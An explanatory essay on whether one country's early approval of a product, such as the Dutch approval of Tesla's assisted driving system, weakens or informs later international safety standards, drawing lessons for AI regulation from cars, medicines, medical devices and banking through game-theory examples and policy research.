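# Early national approvals and later international safety standards: lessons for AI from cars, medicines, medical devices and banking

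## What a national approval is, and what it would mean to weaken a later standard

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a driver-assistance system from the American carmaker Tesla that European Union rules did not yet allow. The system handles many driving tasks and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. At first, the approval applied only in the Netherlands. Each of the other 26 member states could wait for a joint vote or, according to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), recognise the approval on its own roads immediately.

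Fairly often, one country approves a product on its own before any international committee has agreed how safe it must be or how its maker should prove it. A national approval is a decision by one country's authority that firms may sell or use a product in that country. It counts as an early unilateral approval if it comes before a common international rule covers the product, or if the authority grants it by exemption from such a rule, as the Dutch did. An international standard is a common requirement that several states or a standards body have agreed, whether or not it is binding.

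People disagree about how an early national approval affects a later international standard. Some expect lock-in, where the early choice persists because it has become hard to change, and the international standard ends up with a low baseline, meaning the minimum level of safety, and of proof of safety, that it requires. Others expect the approval to give the drafters evidence they could not get any other way. A third group thinks both effects are small compared with those of a country's market size and the procedure for making the rule. Carmakers, drug companies, device makers and banks have all been through some version of early national approval followed by an international standard, and governments are now going through it with artificial intelligence.

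### Approval, recognition and reliance

Not every country approves products before sale. In the EU, a car needs a type approval, which means that an authority tests and certifies a model and the manufacturer may then sell every unit of it. The Dutch authority, RDW, alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the supervisory authority checks them once they are in use. An early approval is therefore much easier to find in Europe, where it has a date, a file and a responsible authority. Under self-certification, a manufacturer can introduce a new feature without prior approval, and the first official decision about it may be an investigation or a recall.

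An approval by exemption need not be lax. Traficom explains that under the EU procedure the Dutch used, the applicant has to show that the new technology is at least as safe and as good for the environment as current requirements demand. Disputes are therefore usually about whether the evidence is sufficient. Two regulators can agree on how safe a car should be and still disagree on whether a year and a half of testing has shown that this one is safe enough.

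Once one authority has approved a product, others can use its decision instead of starting again. Under mutual recognition, they accept the approval as valid and do not repeat the tests. Under reliance, they use the other regulator's assessment as an input but still decide for themselves. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a guide from an international forum of device regulators, treats recognition as one type of reliance, but the distinction is useful because the guide's examples work quite differently. Under an agreement between Australia and the United Kingdom, each side accepts some of the other's device certificates, in the British case without further review. Singapore offers a shortened review for devices that a regulator on its list has already approved, provided the intended use is essentially the same. Its authority can ask for more information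 and keeps the final decision. Brazil does something similar but requires the device to be essentially identical to the one approved abroad.

Under recognition, a mistake by the first authority reaches the second country's patients unchecked, while under reliance at least one more person can catch it, though how closely that person looks will depend on time and staff. The IMDRF guide therefore calls for recognition to be based on evidence that the other authority's requirements satisfy one's own. The EU's CE mark shows why that condition matters. A medical device with the mark can be sold in all 27 member states and several other countries, so the certifying bodies have to be good everywhere, and member states assess them jointly before any of them may start work.

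The World Health Organization encourages regulators to rely on each other's work. Its *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) explains that a regulator that does so can spend its effort on jobs only it can do, such as watching the local market and inspecting local factories. A regulator can also rely on a foreign decision without any agreement, using public documents. The regulator that first approved the product may then have little say over where else its decision is used, and may not know that it is being used.

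### Who writes the common rules

Five bodies matter most for the cases that follow. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, writes regulations that bind the countries that choose to apply them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings medicines regulators and the drug industry together to write technical guidelines, which take effect as each regulator adopts them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes guidance that its members may adopt. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for bank capital that have no legal force until its members write them into national law. For AI, a joint committee of two standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, drafts voluntary standards for companies.

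Only the WP.29 regulations on that list are binding in the ordinary sense, but each country chooses which of them to apply. Voluntary standards can still matter, because legislators can refer to them in statutes and buyers can demand them in contracts. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) describes international AI frameworks as mostly guiding principles without enforcement, but argues that a safety protocol at one large laboratory can change practice faster than a treaty that took years to negotiate.

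The IMDRF guide also distinguishes harmonisation, in which several authorities make their technical requirements uniform, from convergence, in which countries' requirements gradually become more similar as regulators voluntarily adopt the same guidance. With convergence alone, there may never be a single text to judge as weak or strong.

### Three things "weaken" can mean

In the plainest sense, an early national approval weakens a later international standard if the standard demands less than it would have without the approval. Take an invented rule on how soon a car must warn a driver who has stopped paying attention. One country approves a system that warns after six seconds, and some years later an international committee settles on five. The common rule is stricter than the approval, so a minister could cite it as proof that going first did no harm. But if the committee would have chosen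 three seconds without the approval, the approval weakened the rule by two seconds. If it would have chosen eight, the approval strengthened the rule by three. The rule the committee would otherwise have chosen is not written down anywhere. An approval can also weaken a standard if the committee keeps the same number but quietly accepts thinner evidence that a product meets it than it otherwise would have.

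An early national approval can also weaken a later standard by delaying or preventing it. A country that already has the product on its roads may lose interest in negotiating. But a patchwork of national approvals may also bring the standard sooner, by frustrating manufacturers enough that they lobby for a single rule. The effect on timing is hard to judge because international committees are slow anyway. A later standard may be better informed, but more may go wrong in the meantime in countries with no baseline safety rules of their own.

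A standard can also weaken in practice while its text stays the same. Governments can grant exemptions until the rule covers few of the products people buy, or sign up to it and not apply it. Human-rights treaties are the best-documented case of signing up without complying. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2019) notes that some countries ratify with no intention of keeping their commitments, to gain admission to an international organisation or to avoid criticism. A country that used to do more than the standard required can also drop to the minimum without breaking any rule. None of this shows in the text, so detecting it takes data on what regulators do, and an estimate of how many would have failed to apply the rule anyway because they lacked inspectors or money.

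Exemptions can also protect the text of a standard. If a regulator can let one unusual product through under a test of equivalent safety, nobody needs to rewrite the rule for everyone. Whether an exemption protects the standard or weakens it depends a good deal on what the law requires next.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

Political scientists ran into this problem with treaties. By the mid-1990s a number of scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their international agreements, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but disputed that conclusion, arguing that states often comply because they write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore be due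 more to how little a treaty requires than to how well it works.

Almost the same argument applies to early approvals. If a common rule ends up close to what the first country allowed, the approval may have influenced the drafters. Alternatively, the product may have been safe enough, and the first regulator and the committee both recognised this, or the same industry may have lobbied both. Countries also do not go first at random. The first may have the most experienced regulator or the manufacturer's factory, and either could shape the later negotiation even without the approval.

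For a few treaties, researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019) used interrupted time series, a method that projects the pre-treaty trend forward and compares it with what happened afterwards. No earlier study had used such methods to test whether adopting the convention reduced smoking worldwide. The study of the children's convention used synthetic controls, in which a weighted mix of other countries stands in for the country under study. Earlier work using another method had found a weak gain in measles vaccination after ratification and no significant effect on vaccination with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Results for human-rights treaties in general vary with the treaty and the method.

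Those studies had yearly counts of cigarettes or vaccinated children from many countries. A safety standard for a new technology is written only once, and the drafters in every country know about the early approval, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. The remaining evidence is what the negotiators proposed before and after the approval, who changed position, and which clauses match. This evidence can make one explanation much more likely than another, but it seldom rules out the others.

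### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can steer it, but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are clear, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Part of the reason is political, because by then firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it.

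A regulator grants an early approval when it knows least about the product. Approval puts the product into use, which is how anyone learns more about it, but use also builds up a constituency that resists change. People who fear lock-in and people who hope for evidence are therefore often responding to the same approval.

The severity of the dilemma varies a lot. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, finds the tension real and widespread but far from absolute. Regulators coped well where a technology was new but its way of causing harm was familiar, as with pollutants from a new engine. They also coped with civil aviation and nuclear power, where serious accidents are rare and hard to predict, because a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. They struggled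 where the way a technology caused harm was also new, where the risk depended on how people changed their behaviour, and where the technology was too loosely defined to write a rule about. The article puts artificial intelligence in that last group. Driver assistance falls in between, because crashes are well understood but the risk also depends on how drivers' attention changes after a month of hands-free driving.

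Writers on AI policy often cite the dilemma. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, suggests that it may be nowhere more apparent than in AI, whose risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed it at scale. Fewer writers discuss Collingridge's own answer, which was that societies should prefer decisions they can correct. Genus and Stirling explain that by control cost he meant the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken, and that he advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody can estimate the control cost. He also thought that competition between firms or nations makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on perfecting one path and stop looking at others. A country that approves early to win a race takes on this difficulty too.

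### Four questions to put to each case

Nobody can observe the rule that would have existed without the national approval, so it helps to ask how an approval could affect the actual rule.

The law sometimes all but obliges drafters to write the first approval into the later rule. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, an April 2026 letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, points out that once member states authorise an exemption for a new vehicle technology, the European Commission must act at once to adapt the rules concerned. In the Tesla case, that means proposing amendments to a UN regulation. Other fields have no such link, and an approval there can remain a purely national matter.

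An early national approval has more influence on a later standard if other regulators copy it. A standards committee can ignore a single approval in a small market, but a dozen make approval the norm before the committee has met. It also matters whether the other regulators did their own reviews. If ten authorities approved a product by recognising the first decision, their approvals amount to one opinion, rather than the ten there would be if each had looked at the data.

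Allowing a product to be sold in one country does not by itself give other regulators useful evidence, because sales alone produce only anecdotes. Useful data come from post-market surveillance, which collects safety data after a product is on sale, or from conditional approval, which permits sale on limited evidence if the maker gathers more. Other regulators must then be able to get the data. The IMDRF guide notes that test protocols and audit reports are often confidential, and that sharing them may require a formal agreement that can take a long time to negotiate.

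A national approval may be easy to undo on paper, but the practical difficulty depends on the product. EU states vote on Tesla's assisted driving system on 15 December 2026, and a rejection would invalidate the Dutch approval and those of nearly a dozen countries that followed, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). A carmaker can switch off a software feature with an update, though this would anger some customers, whereas removing an implant requires another operation.

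## The view that early approvals lock in weaker rules

If an approval is hard to undo, the first country to grant one may in effect decide for everybody. People who worry about this think that once a product is on sale somewhere, companies, other governments and the negotiators of any later international standard all have new reasons to prefer a looser rule. They seldom accuse early approvers of wanting lower standards.

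People who hold this view give four reasons. Companies may move to the country with weaker rules, and other governments then loosen their own rules to keep companies from leaving. Buyers and manufacturers invest in the approved product, which makes a stricter rule more expensive every year. Negotiators tend to start from the first approval, because it comes with a worked-out set of requirements. And the officials and firms behind the approval often reach the international committee early and well prepared. There is decent evidence that arriving early helps on a committee, but very little that companies move to countries with weaker rules.

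### Companies move and governments loosen

United Nations University compares AI developers to merchants who docked further along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may go to a country with fewer restrictions, which makes avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage. This would lead to a race to the bottom, in which states competing for firms or investment loosen their rules one after another. Countries that compete for cell-therapy companies are also tempted to loosen their rules.

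The university gives no figures on developers who have moved, and most of the evidence elsewhere consists of threats and intentions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But in its evidence to Parliament, Tech Nation pointed to shortages of growth capital and skilled staff, which have little to do with safety rules.

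Governments may loosen their rules before any firm leaves. In July 2023 Chinese regulators published their final rules on generative AI and dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Some scholars read this as a concession to domestic firms in the race with America. But the regulators kept the security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules, and Baidu held its chatbot back for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. This is only one country's adjustment, and the remaining rules were still fairly heavy.

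The theory is stronger than the evidence. Suppose two countries each choose strict or lax rules for a product. In each pair of numbers, Country A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A is lax** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict too and 5 by being lax, because being lax attracts some of B's firms. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict, because it loses firms, and 2 by being lax too. So A does better by being lax regardless of what B does, and the same holds for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both end up with 2 when both could have had 4.

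The outcome of this game does not depend on who moves first. If A commits to strict rules before B has chosen, B chooses lax rules and A gets a payoff of 1. If A commits to lax rules, B chooses lax rules too. In this game, an early approval is only the first visible sign of a shift to weaker rules that would have happened anyway.

In this game, both countries also have a reason to want a strict international standard, though each would be tempted to break it to get the 5. A lax standard needs no policing, since a country that tightened alone would drop from 2 to 1. This is another form of the earlier point from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states find it easy to comply with agreements that require little.

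Countries that regulate alongside each other for decades can do better. Suppose each stays strict until the other loosens, then stays lax for good. A country that loosens first gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain when *d* is above one third. So the race happens only if governments care little about the future or cannot see each other loosening. Quiet exemptions are harder to notice than changes in the law, and so harder to retaliate against.

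### Abiri on deregulation between rivals

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has written the fullest recent account of the competitive argument as applied to AI. Some governments, mainly those in Washington and Beijing, treat safety regulation as a handicap in a race for technological leadership. Abiri calls their reasoning, that a country should win first and fix the problems later, the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri disputes the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down appreciably, and that getting there first makes a country safer despite the poorly controlled systems it has released on the way.

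Leads in AI have been short. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Abiri concludes that rivals catch up within months, for several reasons. The cost of running models fell about 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Developers released about two thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023 as open source, and researchers who change jobs take their know-how with them. American limits on chip exports have also pushed Chinese firms to get more out of less hardware.

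Abiri argues that rules need not slow anyone down much, citing the American drug regulator, the FDA, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992 with fees from drug companies. This shows that a regulator with money and deadlines can be quick. It is weaker evidence that strict rules cause little delay, because more than half of new drugs now go through expedited programmes or carry special designations, and some of the time saved may come from asking for less evidence before approval. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules are expensive, as America's post-2008 banking law was for small banks.

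On security, Abiri expects deregulation to spread the tools for disinformation in the near term and for biological attack within a few years, and eventually to produce AI systems that nobody can recall. A government that deregulates takes on permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

The claim that matters most for later common rules is that rivalry makes each power wary of any limit that might bind it more than its opponent. Abiri notes that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain, contains only one binding commitment, to meet again, and that the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers is voluntary. Both texts are weak, but it is hard to tell whether rivalry made them so, since a first summit on a new subject would probably have produced a cautious declaration anyway. The article also does not follow any product from a national approval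 to an international standard, so it supports the idea of a race better than the idea of lock-in.

Abiri's claim that regulation barely slows firms down also changes the game, because a country that is lax alone would gain much less than 5, say 3. Strict is then the best reply to strict, because 4 beats 3, while lax is still the best reply to lax. The game now has two stable outcomes, and the countries reach the bad one only if each expects the other to loosen. On this account the race is largely a mistake, which better information and some trust could correct. If regulation does slow firms down considerably, the countries would need enforcement as well. Abiri and the governments the article criticises disagree about how much regulation slows firms down, and the examples from drugs and finance do not settle that question for AI.

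### Products already in use

Economists have studied lock-in mostly through cases unrelated to safety. The best known is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. Even so, by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

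David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists learned on QWERTY from the outset. Three conditions then kept the layout in place. The machine had to match the typist's training. Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each additional machine made it more useful to learn the layout. Retraining was also expensive, while changing keyboards was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

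This suggests looking for whoever has made an investment they cannot recover. With a new medical device, that may be the surgeons who trained on it more than the company that makes it.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed with a model that early chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it. Puffert's survey of this literature, *Path Dependence*, reproduces some of Arthur's numbers. One technology is worth 10 to its first user, and 1 more for every ten people who have already adopted it. Its rival is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten adopters. With 30 adopters each, both would be worth 13, and with 90 each, the rival would be worth 31 and the first technology 19. But each new user compares only their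 current values, so everyone chooses the first technology and the rival never gets the users it needs. In the case of approvals, the first technology corresponds to the product a country can approve now, and the rival to a safer version that needs a few more years of development.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis have criticized this literature. They argue that people with foresight and some means of coordinating will avoid the inferior path. For example, the owner of the better technology could sell it at a loss until enough people had adopted it. If nobody finds it worth paying to switch, the supposedly inferior outcome is the best one available after counting the cost of switching. They also found that the evidence for a much better keyboard came from dubious experiments, and that its real advantage was between two and six per cent. Puffert replies that in the cases that interest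 David and Arthur, people could not foresee the payoffs. David had presented the keyboard as an illustration and left open how much of the economy works this way.

Liebowitz and Margolis are about half right about safety rules. An international committee can coordinate, which typewriter buyers had no way of doing, but foresight is harder to achieve than coordination, as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

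Electrical plugs are a closer parallel to safety standards. In *Standards for global markets*, a study of how international product standards come about, Büthe and Mattli (2010) explain that some countries' plugs and sockets are less safe than they could be, and that the differences between countries impede trade. A common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, the replacement of every outlet in many countries. Engineers have not found a plug that fits more than a few countries' sockets and is at least as safe as today's. Existing products clearly stand in the way of a better rule here, but sockets are in the walls of every house, and a product that has been on sale in one country for eighteen months is far less entrenched.

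### Getting to the committee first

An approval can influence a standard before many people have bought the product. In the invented example of a car that must warn an inattentive driver, the country that approved a warning after six seconds comes to the negotiations with a test procedure, a file of results and a manufacturer who can answer questions. Delegations that would prefer three seconds have to argue for lowering that figure. The European Transport Safety Council has pointed out that EU law gives an authorised exemption this kind of head start.

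The procedures of ISO and the IEC, which together produce about 80% of international product standards, also favour those who get involved early. Members first decide a standard's scope and basic principles, then fill in the details through successive drafts. They cannot reopen what they settled at an earlier stage unless they reject the whole draft. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition on technical grounds, so a committee can overrule a delegation that is merely uneasy. A regulator that has already tested a product will have technical grounds for its objections. Büthe and Mattli conclude in a later chapter, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, that these procedures reward early involvement that nobody contests.

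Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002 to test how much being early matters, and received 1,385 responses. Early involvement was by far the most highly rated reason for success in changing a draft, with 73% of American and 79% of European firms calling it important or very important. European firms also heard about new standards sooner. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm can still change the technical content, 83% of European firms typically knew about a standard that affected them, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms. First drafts were also somewhat closer to European practice. Firms rated how often a new proposal differed from what they already did on a five-point scale, where 2 means "sometimes". American firms averaged 2.42 and European firms 2.06,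 a difference that is statistically significant but not large.

The explanation lies in how countries organise standard-setting at home. Most European countries have a single national standards body, built much like ISO, which passes information down from ISO and takes a common national position back up to it. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations that share what they know only with their own members. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) argues that such differences, largely accidents of history, make some countries' firms first movers and others second movers. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, by the same scholars (The Regulatory Review, 2011), challenges the rival explanation from market size, arguing that influence in international standards bodies does not simply follow states' economic power.

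The survey is good evidence that participating early in standard-setting helps, though it relies on firms' reports of their own success. But it is about early participation, not early approval, and a country can do either without the other. The two probably go together fairly often, because approving a product gives the regulator experience and the manufacturer a strong interest in the outcome. The survey did not measure whether the resulting standards were strict or loose. It also covers only ISO and the IEC, whose joint committee drafts AI standards; car and medicines regulators negotiate in other bodies, under other rules.

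### When everyone wants to match

Mattli and Büthe build on a game that economists call the Battle of the Sexes, rather than on the Prisoner's Dilemma. All the countries would rather share a standard than not, but they disagree about which one. Suppose the country that moves first prefers lax rules and the country that follows prefers strict ones. The first mover's result is listed first in each pair.

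| | Follower is lax | Follower is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover is lax** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **First mover is strict** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If the first mover commits to lax rules, the follower gets 3 by matching them and 1 by insisting on strict rules, so it matches. The first mover gets its favourite outcome, and the follower loosens its rules even though no firm threatened to leave. This is the most persuasive form of the lock-in argument because it works without a reckless government or a dishonest company, as long as the follower dislikes having different rules more than it dislikes lax ones.

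But suppose the first mover has committed itself to strict rules, perhaps after a scandal at home. The follower now gets 4 by matching and 1 by going its own way, so it matches again and is better off than before. If the country that prefers strict rules goes first, it chooses them, and the lax country follows for a payoff of 3. Going first works equally well for strict and lax rules, so lock-in by itself preserves whatever level came first rather than lowering it.

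Abiri relies on this symmetry too. Some claim that whoever builds advanced AI first will keep a growing advantage, and Abiri responds that early governance also reinforces itself, since safety standards attract talent and investment and international agreements provide a framework for cooperation. The EU is counting on a similar effect from its AI Act, although Csernatoni (2024) cautions in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that other countries may not follow.

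Which game a real case resembles depends on what happens to a country that is lax while the others stay strict. If the lax country attracts the others' firms, the countries are competing, and only an enforceable agreement will keep rules strict. If its own firms cannot sell abroad, the countries want matching rules. They will then largely keep to a common standard without enforcement, but they will disagree over who chooses it.

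### Are early approvers laxer, and are they stuck?

The view that early approvals lock in weaker rules also assumes that early approvers are usually laxer than later ones. This is plausible because a regulator that asks for less will finish reviewing the same application sooner, and a company that can choose where to apply first will probably go where it expects approval. A strict early rule, such as the EU's on AI, is not a counterexample, because adopting a rule early is different from being the first country to allow a product.

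Still, a regulator may approve a product first because of its experience or a local factor, not because it is lax. It may also accept less evidence than other regulators would and impose tougher conditions in return. The claim could in principle be tested by comparing what the first approver required of a product with what later approvers required of the same one. Neither the economists who write about path dependence nor Abiri makes that comparison.

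The view also depends on approvals being hard to reverse. In the earlier game where everyone wants to match, suppose the payoffs are amounts and the first mover can withdraw its lax approval at a loss of *c*. If the follower insists on strict rules, the first mover gets 1 by keeping its approval and 3 − *c* by withdrawing it, so it withdraws whenever *c* is less than 2. The follower can foresee this, so it holds out and gets 4. It gives in only when *c* is more than 2. An approval that is easy to reverse therefore gives the first mover very little influence over the later standard, provided other countries are willing to accept a period of mismatch.

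That period can matter a good deal. Büthe and Mattli describe a safety standard for skis that Japan adopted in 1986 at the request of its young ski industry. No foreign manufacturer's skis met the standard. The justification was that Japanese snow was different. The American and European governments began a trade dispute, and the Japanese withdrew the standard, but by then that winter's sales season was effectively over.

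## The view that early approvals supply the evidence good standards need

Some people think early approvals provide evidence for good standards, because a product has to be in use somewhere before anyone can write a good rule about it. For example, letting people use foreign skis in Japan for a winter and counting the injuries would have tested Japan's claim that its snow was different.

Track and laboratory tests reveal many faults but little about how people behave once they are used to a product, and a rare fault may not appear until thousands of people have used the product for months. A committee that writes a rule before then has to guess, and may make the rule too strict or too lax. In the invented example where delegations argue over whether a car should warn an inattentive driver after three seconds or six, nobody has crash data until some country has such cars on its roads. If only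 one country approves them, the others can learn from its experience without exposing their own drivers.

On this view, it is fine for negotiators to start from the first approval, since it may be the only proposal with results. But those results have to answer the committee's question. Cars that warn drivers after six seconds provide crash rates only for a six-second warning. To learn about three seconds, the first country would have to require the shorter warning in some cars, and a regulator deciding only whether to allow the product has no particular reason to do that.

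### States as laboratories

The best-known statement of the idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 US Supreme Court case. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and the Court sided with Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence and challenged the law. Brandeis likened a state to a laboratory in which its citizens could test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country" (Teaching American History, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*). Judges have since used the remark to defend letting states set their own policy on matters as different as medical marijuana and jury procedure, according to *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007).

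Oklahoma's experiment was a restriction, so the argument covers strict early rules as well as early approvals. Ice also suits the argument unusually well because it does not travel far. A car can cross a border the day after its owner buys it, and where other countries recognise the first approval, firms can sell the product there too. The experiment then also affects people in the rest of the country or the world.

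Brandeis did not explain how the other states would find out what happened. In *Learning from Difference* (2008), the governance scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe a fuller arrangement, which they call experimentalist governance and find in many areas of EU policy. Member states and EU institutions agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. National authorities choose their own methods, but in return must regularly report their results and defend them to peers who have tried other methods. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle repeats.

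Under this arrangement, a common rule exists from the start, but everyone expects to change it. This somewhat weakens the lock-in argument, since a poor first choice will be reconsidered. Sabel and Zeitlin expect the arrangement to work where no party can impose its own solution and none is sure which solution is best. A country that approves a product early and hosts the manufacturer's factory may already be quite sure which solution is best, so the second condition may not hold.

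### Five countries and one trial

Suppose five equal countries face the same new product, and everyone agrees that it has a 60% chance of being safe. It is worth +10 to each country that adopts it if it is safe and −30 if it is unsafe. Full approval then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 for any one country, so none approves the product, even though it is probably safe.

Suppose one country runs a trial at one-tenth scale, which shows whether the product is safe. The expected loss from the trial is a tenth of 6, or 0.6. If the product is safe, the country approves it fully and gains 10, and if not, it stops. The probability that the product is safe is 0.6, so the expected gain from approval after the trial is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which leaves the country 5.4 ahead on average. If it shares the result, each of the other four countries gains 6 on average without the loss from a trial.

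| | Trial country | Each other country | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody approves** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All approve at once** | −6 | −6 | −30 |
| **Small trial, result shared** | 5.4 | 6 | 29.4 |
| **Small trial, result secret** | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| **Trial grows to full scale, result shared** | −6 | 6 | 18 |
| **Trial catches only 30% of unsafe products, but all trust it** | −3 | −2.4 | −12.6 |

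If the trial country keeps its result secret, more than four fifths of the possible gain is lost. Other countries could guess the result from whether the trial country went on to approve the product, but that helps only if they believe it based its decision on the evidence rather than on its interest in the factory.

The trial also has to be small. Each of the others would rather wait and get 6 than run the trial and get 5.4, and this difference grows with the size of the trial. Suppose the five countries decide simultaneously without consulting each other, and each is equally likely to run a trial. In equilibrium, each runs one with a probability of about 44%, and there is a 6% chance that nobody does. A half-scale trial costs 3 instead of 0.6, so each country runs one with a probability of only 16%, and there is a 42% chance that nobody does, even though any of them would still gain by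 running one alone.

If the trial country cannot stop and the trial grows to full scale, its expected result is −6, the same as if it had approved the product blind. The five countries together still gain 18, because the other four watch and learn, but no government would knowingly volunteer. Even if the chance of being unable to withdraw an unsafe product is only one half, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 6, more than the 5.4 the trial was worth.

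The trial also has to be able to detect the harm. If approving a safe product gains a country 10 and approving an unsafe one loses it 30, the country should approve only when it is more than 75% sure that the product is safe. If it starts out 60% sure, a clean trial result raises its confidence above 75% only if such trials catch unsafe products more than half the time. If they catch 30%, a clean result raises its confidence to just 68%, and it should still refuse. Countries that take the clean result as proof of safety lose an average of 2.4 each, so a bad trial can do more damage than no trial.

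A trial that is small enough to be cheap may well be too small to detect rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has roughly a 10% chance of including even one case. A 50% chance would require about 7,000 users, and doctors or crash investigators might still attribute a single case to another cause. Several countries could run the same trial and pool the results, as regulators of medical devices sometimes arrange, or the first country could approve the product conditionally and keep collecting data at full scale. But pooling requires an agreement before the first approval, and conditional approval at full scale makes the product harder to withdraw.

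### Why countries wait for each other

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models governments that can also choose what kind of experiment to run. In the basic model, two districts, which could equally be countries, each choose a type of policy and decide whether to spend resources experimenting with it. Each district sees both results, then chooses one of the two policies. An experiment succeeds with some probability, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Each district also has a preferred type of policy, and it loses more the further its final choice is from that type.

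In one of their numerical cases, an experiment costs 1/4 and succeeds one time in three. A country on its own would experiment, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. If an identical neighbour is already experimenting, the country's own experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. That has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the country waits and copies its neighbour.

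Countries with different preferences wait less for each other's results, because a policy that succeeds next door suits them less well. In the model, each country therefore experiments with a policy that its neighbour will find unattractive, even if the policy is somewhat worse for itself, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment. Both would be better off if each chose a policy slightly closer to the other's preferences, so that either could use the other's result. Brandeis's laboratories, left to themselves, therefore tend to produce results that are of little use to their neighbours. Countries that differ moderately can do better than identical ones, since they have less need to choose policies that put their neighbours off.

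Callander and Harstad then add a central government that cannot direct the experiments but will impose one of the two policies on every country afterwards. If only one policy has succeeded, the government chooses it. Otherwise it chooses whichever the median voter prefers. Once the experiments are over, this is wasteful, because one country must adopt a policy it likes less even if its own worked. But countries that expect it have a new reason to experiment, since a country that succeeds may see its policy adopted everywhere and one that does nothing may end up with its neighbour's failed policy. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament.

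In the same numerical case without harmonisation, both countries experiment only if each would be at least 0.25 worse off under the neighbour's type of policy than under its own. When they expect harmonisation, a difference of 0.17 is enough. Their experiments therefore don't need to be as far apart, and more of what they learn is useful to both.

The prospect of harmonisation can encourage experiments only when they are unlikely to succeed. If success is more likely than not, it discourages them, because a country that succeeds may still have to give up its policy for a neighbour's equally successful one. With *n* countries, harmonisation can help only if the probability of success is below 1/*n*. For five countries that is 20%, far below the 60% in the example above. The comparison is loose, because each country in the model runs a separate experiment, while the five in the example all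 test the same product. Still, it suggests that the promise of a common rule does little to encourage trials of products that will probably turn out well.

Sharing results also has a drawback in the model, because the easier a success is to copy, the more tempting it is to wait for another country's. Some opacity can therefore leave both countries better off. A neater solution is for the country that copies to pay the one that did the work. With the right payment, the model's best outcome is reached without any harmonisation. In the five-country example, if each of the four onlookers paid only 0.12, all five would end up with 5.88 and none would have a reason to wait.

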